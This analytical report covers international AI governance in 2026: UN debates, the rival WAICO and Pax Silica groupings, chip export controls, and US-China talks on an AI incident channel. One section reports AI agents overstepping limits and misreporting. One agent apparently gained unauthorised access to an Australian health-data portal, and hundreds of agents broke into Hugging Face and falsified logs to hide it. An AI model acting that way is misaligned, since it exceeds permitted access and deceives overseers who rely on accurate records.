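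Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to speak as well, but a Chinese state news report of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), names only the other four. The Council thus appears to have heard about the risks of frontier AI from American developers but not from Chinese ones.

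According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an agreement in stages. Governments would start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system for AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) presents these as three areas of cooperation without putting them in order, and includes common standards for testing models. Stanciuc, like Roytburg, reports that the narrow agreements would come first.

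A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is a sensible place to start because nearly every state has already renounced such weapons by treaty, though this also means the ban would require little new restraint. Verification would be hard. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* notes that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft text. If verification has to come before the alert system, the alert system might be delayed for years, even though it is easier to set up. Governments could exchange warnings without inspecting anyone, and American officials had proposed a warning channel to China that same week.

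The four speakers disagreed about much else, but all wanted governments or companies to share more information about incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast reporting and secure channels for disclosing vulnerabilities. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by OpenAI's agents in July, suggested making companies share complete records of their agents' actions. The executives have commercial interests. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models. Delangue, who urged the Council to spread power through open-source AI, runs a company built around open models. Because speakers with these different interests agree on incident reporting, it is a stronger candidate than measures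 that favour one kind of company.

The governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any international dialogue to proceed by consensus, which would in effect give every participant a veto.

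Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, argued that bodies like the Council should share good practice and not build a "global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. The Council cannot adopt binding limits while this remains American policy, even if its other members want them.

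China's position sounded more favourable to governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" and forming cliques that force others to choose between technologies, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. At another Council debate on 24 November, he called the UN the main channel for global technology governance and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He offered no limit on China's own models in these reported remarks, so, as in Paris, China could appear cooperative while giving up little.

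Pakistan made a related objection when it told the Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries probably share this worry. To them, a strict regime to control frontier AI could look much like the American chip controls they already resent.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not India, the United States or any EU member. Ten of the 29 are African, although participants in the July discussion described the group as having few African members.

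Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories, and China had become the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). India is very unlikely to be among the later signatories, because its signature would have been major news. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of the Russian government's decree, so the organisation may not yet exist in law.

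Unlike the summit declarations, WAICO's founding agreement is meant to create a permanent organisation under international law, based in Shanghai. That makes it more substantial than anything the summits produced, but its purpose is mainly development. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, issued by the conference that hosted the signing and published by Jiemian, says that WAICO will help developing countries catch up in AI and will respect state sovereignty. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* lists aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source AI among WAICO's other functions. Zakon.kz's summary, *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, adds that it covers civilian purposes only. None of these accounts mentions inspections, penalties or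 limits on frontier development.

Members seem to have joined for practical benefits. The Kazakh summary cites access to good practice and a smaller technological gap, while a Russian deputy prime minister said that membership would help promote Russian products abroad. Participants in the July discussion called the organisation more an exercise in appearances than a set of clear commitments.

The chair's statement goes further on serious threats than the New Delhi declaration. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for leading companies to develop frontier models prudently, and it supports emergency mechanisms "on a global scale" against misuse by terrorists and criminals. But it sets out the position of the conference's chair, and signing the founding agreement did not commit WAICO's members to those points.

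### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths among countries friendly to the United States. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement there in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

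India joined the American-led grouping in February 2026, during its own AI summit. It has apparently not joined the Chinese-led one, although it has signed texts on AI with China in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. This qualifies India's claim to independence from both sides, because it is willing to discuss principles with China but has tied itself more closely to the United States for chips and investment. Joining the Chinese-led organisation, which is based in Shanghai, would also have been awkward because India is a rival of China and Pakistan is among the founders.

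In July the State Department invited proposals for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals. These sums are small for such an ambitious initiative. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. They said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government had held up the release of one of Anthropic's. The EU's membership is therefore better evidence of concern about supplies than of agreement with Washington about AI safety.

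### Division, or parts of a later framework

The strongest argument that these groupings will split governance concerns technical standards. WAICO intends to align its members' standards, and participants in the July discussion thought that the United States and China might set different ones for AI agents. If two blocs define an incident or test a dangerous capability differently, negotiators will have to reconcile those differences before they can reach a later agreement, and by then companies and officials will have built their systems around one version. Some participants also feared that the two groupings would encourage governments to see every question about AI as a choice between Washington and Beijing.

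But WAICO is mainly about developing countries' access to AI and Pax Silica mainly about supply chains, and neither has a rival set of rules for frontier models that would have to be merged. A country can also belong to both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. According to the chair's statement, WAICO will be open to all countries and will look for ways to cooperate with other international organisations. The statement also supports the UN panel and Dialogue. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the Shanghai conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative on AI governance.

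The Toda Peace Institute argues that technologies with universal consequences need institutions built for rivals as well as friends, and points to the inspection system for nuclear materials. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica currently meets that standard. A full merger is also very unlikely, because the United States would hardly join an organisation based in Shanghai and Pax Silica exists largely to make its members less dependent on China.

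Links between the two on a few narrow subjects are more plausible. Members of both groupings could use the same definition of an AI incident without joining each other's organisations, and the UN could provide the meeting place. One participant in the July discussion thought the UN's best role was to coordinate existing bodies without creating new frameworks. Others doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models. The UN effort could also lose momentum under Guterres's successor, who, Chatham House notes, could not abolish the Dialogue alone but could give it less priority.

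## How the three powers compete

The United States has far more computing power and private investment than China, yet its best public models were only slightly ahead in comparisons from early 2025. Europe trails both. All three want to lead in AI, or at least to avoid depending on the others. That makes them competitors, but there is stronger evidence that the United States is racing than that China or Europe is.

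### Compute, investment and models

The UN scientific panel estimates that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 "largest-known" AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. The estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, assigns each cluster to the country where it is located. The panel also counted the notable models that institutions in each country produced that year. The figures on investment and performance below come mainly from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as Abiri (2025) reports them in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

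| Measure | United States | China | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | Undisclosed clusters, and who uses the machines |
| Notable AI models produced, 2025 | 59 | 35 | How capable or widely used they are |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion | Government money |
| Best model in a public vote, February 2025 | Ahead by 1.7% | Behind by 1.7% | Unreleased models and dangerous skills |

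Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres, so they can use more computing power than China's 15% share suggests. Chinese operators also have good reason not to disclose chips that reached them in breach of export controls. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, while the panel's figures imply five times. Both put the United States far ahead, but negotiators would need much more reliable numbers to cap each side's compute.

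The gap between the United States and China is smallest in model performance. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a mathematics test. Part of this convergence comes from the tests, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will get nearly the same score. Users' votes are also a poor measure of skills such as finding software vulnerabilities. Companies have kept releasing new models in the more than a year and a half since then, so the figures show that China caught up quickly in 2024 but not how many months behind it is now.

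Europe's position is harder to measure because the panel groups it with the rest of the world, including Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The whole group has 10% of the computing power and produced 13 notable models, which is two-thirds of China's computing power and just over a third of its notable models. Europe's own share must be smaller. The panel also found that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models (UN News, 2026).

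### The United States: from chip sales to rented chips

The Trump administration aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to an executive order from January 2025. Its main instrument against China is a set of export controls dating from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. A year later the bureau extended the controls to less powerful chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also required licences for exports to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

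President Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, went further. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but exempted 18 allies and partners and capped exports to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, though it kept the older controls on China.

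Washington later let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. That is a fair reading, because a government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware.

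On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, this time on rented computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China, or in other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing power. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The two counts are consistent if the newer chips are a little over twice as powerful.

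The threshold is very low, since developers train frontier models on far more chips. This makes it harder for a company to split a large project among several sites, but it also covers ordinary commercial work. The control can also apply to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese customers on this scale, its owner must obtain authorisation. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. Such records could one day help inspectors check compliance with a negotiated limit on compute, though for now one side alone decides their purpose.

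The rule is not a complete ban, because the bureau will judge applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The American restrictions therefore focus on hardware, although publishing a model's weights can spread a dangerous capability further than any shipment of chips.

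Domestic politics influenced the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, resigned that month amid a scandal. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy drove the rule, according to VOA. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* that the rule reflected political pressure and power struggles between departments. But the House had already passed a bill against remote access in January, so the scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content.

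### China: its own chips and published models

President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, in April 2025 that China should master core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software. Each time the United States tightens its controls, it strengthens the case for this policy. Abiri reports that Chinese companies responded to the controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing power abroad and speeding up their own development. The controls still put these companies at a disadvantage compared with those that can simply buy the chips they need.

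China's best-known AI success came in January 2025, when DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's o1 model at a reported training cost of about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher. Its success showed that clever engineering could make up for weaker hardware, but it still relied on American-designed chips, Nvidia's H800s.

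DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. This gives foreign users an alternative to American companies, which matters to governments that worry about Washington cutting off access. China's delegate at Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, called for open-source availability and said all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. But publishing weights makes some later agreements harder, because governments that wanted to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation would have to act before the developer released the model.

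China also regulates AI at home more than American politicians often suggest. In July 2023 it issued binding measures that require providers of public generative AI services to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration, rather than China's association of AI safety institutions, have the power to delay a product.

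These rules are a weaker precedent for restraint than they appear. They mainly control what a service may tell the public, and the final version was softer than the draft, which would have required licences for all services before launch. Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the technology's development, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. So China has shown that it can slow its companies, but it has done so mostly to keep political control.

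### Europe: a regulator that wants to catch up

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating frontier models by law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines. The duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU. The Act therefore establishes reporting duties within the EU market that are missing internationally, but it does not cover military uses.

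Europe is also easing some of its rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The duties on frontier models are separate, so the delay affects serious threats only indirectly, but it shows that European governments also worry about burdening their companies. According to Abiri, the Commission had already asked in April 2025 how to reduce the cost of compliance, especially for smaller firms.

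That same month the Commission published an AI Continent Action Plan, which aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI. If the legal scholar Anu Bradford is right, deregulation alone is unlikely to achieve this, even if Europe weakens the AI Act considerably. She attributes Europe's technology gap much more to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets than to digital regulation.

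In hardware, Europe is a partner of the United States and depends on it. The Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment before the American rules of October 2023, and Mondaq describes part of those rules as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese measures. The Diffusion Rule exempted only ten of the EU's 27 members from its licence requirement. It never took full effect, but it gave the other 17 a reason to want technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to run important technology without a foreign government's permission. The EU later decided to join Pax Silica, which is consistent with the same concern.

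Europe is mainly a regulator that depends on American hardware and wants to compete in developing AI. This limits its influence on a global framework. European officials can offer tested legal text and access to a large market, but little restraint of their own, because Europe has few frontier developers to restrain. American politicians also use European law as a warning. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

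### Is there a race to superintelligence?

Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, though he does not deny that China and the United States compete. He attributes this claim almost entirely to American-linked actors.

Plenty of American material supports him. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that would match competent humans at most cognitive tasks. In a 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", criticised state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also spoke of global competition while asking for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The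 companies may believe what they wrote, but they also stood to gain from it. Rendall and colleagues compare this with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

On the Chinese side, Rendall and colleagues base their doubts about a race on China's public statements and actions. They also see less secrecy and weaker control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes China's 2023 rules as fairly heavy-handed, and analysts in China warned that the rules might slow Chinese firms more than Western ones. A government that feared losing everything by coming second would probably not hold back a chatbot over its political content.

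Abiri argues that Chinese party leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" for competition among major powers. These statements are competitive, but none mentions superintelligence or survival, so they support a weaker claim than Abiri's. In a 2025 speech, Xi also warned of unprecedented risks.

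A better reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that public statements reveal little about a government that deliberates in private. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer China's intentions from official messages and changes to its rules. Chinese attitudes may also be shifting. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. China's smaller supply of chips could also hide a wish to race, because a country that cannot build the largest data centres may look restrained without having chosen to be.

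On present evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the narrow claim, though the discovery of hidden state projects that had taken over much of China's computing power would be strong evidence against him. Even American officials' statements can be ambiguous. The Republican congressman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as protecting America's lead in the "race for super intelligence". He may have meant AI in general, because Washington now uses the term that way. But governments act on what they believe about each other. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted, and the chip controls give Chinese officials a reason to believe it.

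### How rivalry weakens agreements

Abiri argues that the idea of a race reduces ambitious international proposals to minimal pledges, citing the Bletchley Declaration, whose firmest commitment was to meet again. Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, since later summit texts grew weaker partly because their hosts wanted to discuss AI adoption. It is easier to document four specific ways that rivalry weakens agreements: fear of losing a lead, secrecy, distrust of a rival's motives, and the use of safety and security rules as trade weapons.

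Fear of losing a lead makes governments reluctant to accept limits on AI, even at home. Abiri says that Washington argues against international caps on frontier models because authoritarian rivals would ignore them. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI made a similar argument, warning that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law, so this fear does not always decide policy. It can also fade, as it seems to have done for Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, but by September 2026 he was asking the Security Council for agreements with them.

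Secrecy deprives other governments of the facts they would need for an agreement. In 2023 intruders stole details of OpenAI's internal AI development, and the breach became public only in July 2024, when a newspaper reported it. A working system of incident reports would have alerted other developers to such a theft much sooner. Companies also hide security failures from customers and competitors, so rivalry with China may not have been the reason for the silence. But a race gives governments a reason to tolerate such silence, since a rival could learn from a public report which laboratories are vulnerable.

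The reaction to the November rule shows how distrust of motives deepens disputes. The US Commerce Department presented the rule as closing a gap in controls that protect national security. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese industry, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry claimed that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted that the dispute could affect the two countries' first dialogue on AI safety. Better inspections would not settle this kind of dispute, because each side could know exactly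 what the other was doing and still disagree about why.

Security rules can also give a country's companies a trade advantage, which gives other countries a reason to reject genuine safety limits later. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning discouraged customers from buying the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. The November rule exempts certain American-linked companies from the new licence requirement in the five countries, which gives them an advantage over local competitors. Both measures are security controls, not rules about model safety, but the governments they affect may not care about the distinction. If the United States later proposed a cap on compute to prevent a catastrophe, Chinese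 officials would have reason to ask whether it was another chip control.

### Would deregulation win a race?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win in AI. He argues that if every power acts on this belief, all of them become more vulnerable, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation". He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation serves it only if three premises hold, all of which he considers false: that a lead in AI will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security gained by being first exceeds the dangers created on the way.

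Abiri's case against lasting leads is fairly strong. Besides the narrowing gap in test scores, he cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running AI models between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers openly released about two-thirds of new foundation models in 2023, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. But lower computing costs help the leader as well as the followers. The evidence also comes from a period when humans did most of the research, so it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion too fast for a rival to copy. Abiri concedes that a one-year lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive advantages.

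The evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Abiri notes that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and that the American drug regulator reduced its median review from 26.6 months to 9.9. Both figures compare slow regulation with faster regulation, so neither shows that regulation is faster than none. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI rules, but the investors were calling for clearer regulation of digital assets. IBM's finding that better records of data sources cut clearance times by more than half is more relevant, though IBM was reporting on its own programme.

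Abiri cites ERNIE Bot's six-month wait as evidence that China regulates strictly, but also argues that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Both can be true, but six months is a long delay if leads last only months. His more modest conclusion, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, is easier to defend. It also matters for a global framework, because governments could adopt measures that place a light burden on developers, such as incident reports, without waiting for their rivals, while limits on training that place a heavy burden on them would need an agreement and a way to check it.

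On the final premise, Abiri argues that racing without rules makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later spreads the means to make biological weapons, and eventually encourages companies to deploy systems that nobody can control. This is convincing for threats from criminals and terrorists, who benefit from weak safeguards whichever country is ahead. It is less likely to persuade someone who thinks coming second would be worse than these dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

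The most serious argument for racing is that a lead could be used to improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would prioritize safety once it was ahead. The second assumption currently looks doubtful, because the administration's representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

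## The US-China talks of 2026

China and the United States agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of dangerous AI events. In the same year, Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing threatened to retaliate, so the talks test whether rivals can agree while they compete. By early December, they had produced two short, nearly identical statements and an unwritten understanding about military AI, but no limits that either side could verify.

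### Nuclear weapons in 2024, AI agents in 2026

Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither leader had much reason to let AI make that decision. The agreement did not cover the systems that detect an attack or advise a leader how to respond, where AI could mislead the human who decides. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, little further cooperation followed until the spring of 2026.

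By then both governments had more immediate worries. Anthropic had withheld a powerful model, Mythos, from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal holding health data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they had done.

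Neither incident involved China, but each showed how an accident could look like an attack. If American AI agents had entered a Chinese government network in the same way, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American software and evidence of a cover-up. The two countries had already agreed to a dialogue in May, but the incidents probably explain why the later talks concentrated on warnings.

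### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. During the visit, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a worry for both countries. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended official talks on much the same subject in 2025.

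The summit settled little else about technology. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called it almost unfruitful on science and technology. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) argues that Washington advertised deals from the summit while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and that both gained from the ambiguity. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested to AFP that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere for the AI talks. That would make the AI talks easier to hold, but it would also remove chip exports, which China wants most from the United States, from their agenda.

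In July Reuters reported that the two countries would hold AI talks in September, the first under the Trump administration (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). People on both sides saw the talks partly as a move in the competition. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, especially after 28 countries had entered AI partnerships with China in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). Governments with such motives can still want to prevent accidents, but a delegation will say less if it expects its counterpart to be gathering intelligence.

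Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders' meeting at the White House. Bessent called the meeting successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reported that Bessent said these risks included agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The earlier talks were more specific than anything the leaders later published.

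### The two September texts

Trump lowered expectations before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. He had also dismissed fears that AI might threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. But at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

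The White House published its account of the results late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both passages on AI, which are only three sentences in the American version and two or three in the Chinese.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
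| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The countries agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

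The differences in status and date are small, though a meeting in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. The wording is otherwise so close that officials must have worked from a common draft. In both texts, the countries promise a channel that did not yet exist and an exchange of views, which commits neither country to change its conduct.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Trump claimed that Xi "seemed to like" it. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. It politely avoided adopting the term. Its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", but China went on writing "AI".

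The difference in names may not matter in practice, because Washington uses the new name for AI in general. But no existing system is superintelligent in the usual sense, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the agent involved was not advanced enough to count as SI. A definition of "incident" would prevent this, but neither text contains one. The two governments published their agreement without a common name for its subject, although agreeing on terms is the easiest step towards a framework.

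China listed eight outcomes, on subjects including AI, tariffs, narcotics and two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could also matter for AI, because officers warned about a malfunctioning military system would need someone to call.

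### From Bessent's speech to the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Testing before release was not in the September texts and would be a useful addition, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. But Bessent was describing his own expectations, and he also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

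Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The Chinese account mentions no rule on military AI.

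That rule became public the next day, when Bessent gave another interview to CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. The first is much stricter, because it would require a human to take part even when an air-defence system chooses which missile to shoot down, while the second would require a human only to approve the start of a campaign, after which machines could choose every target.

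VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. Without a text, nobody can tell which version the leaders accepted, or whether Xi would describe it as Bessent did. The general idea is believable because it fits what Xi said about human control and extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. Both countries had declined to endorse the military principles from the A Coruña summit in February, so their agreement in Shenzhen is some evidence that they prefer bilateral commitments. The vagueness of the understanding may also have made it easier to accept.

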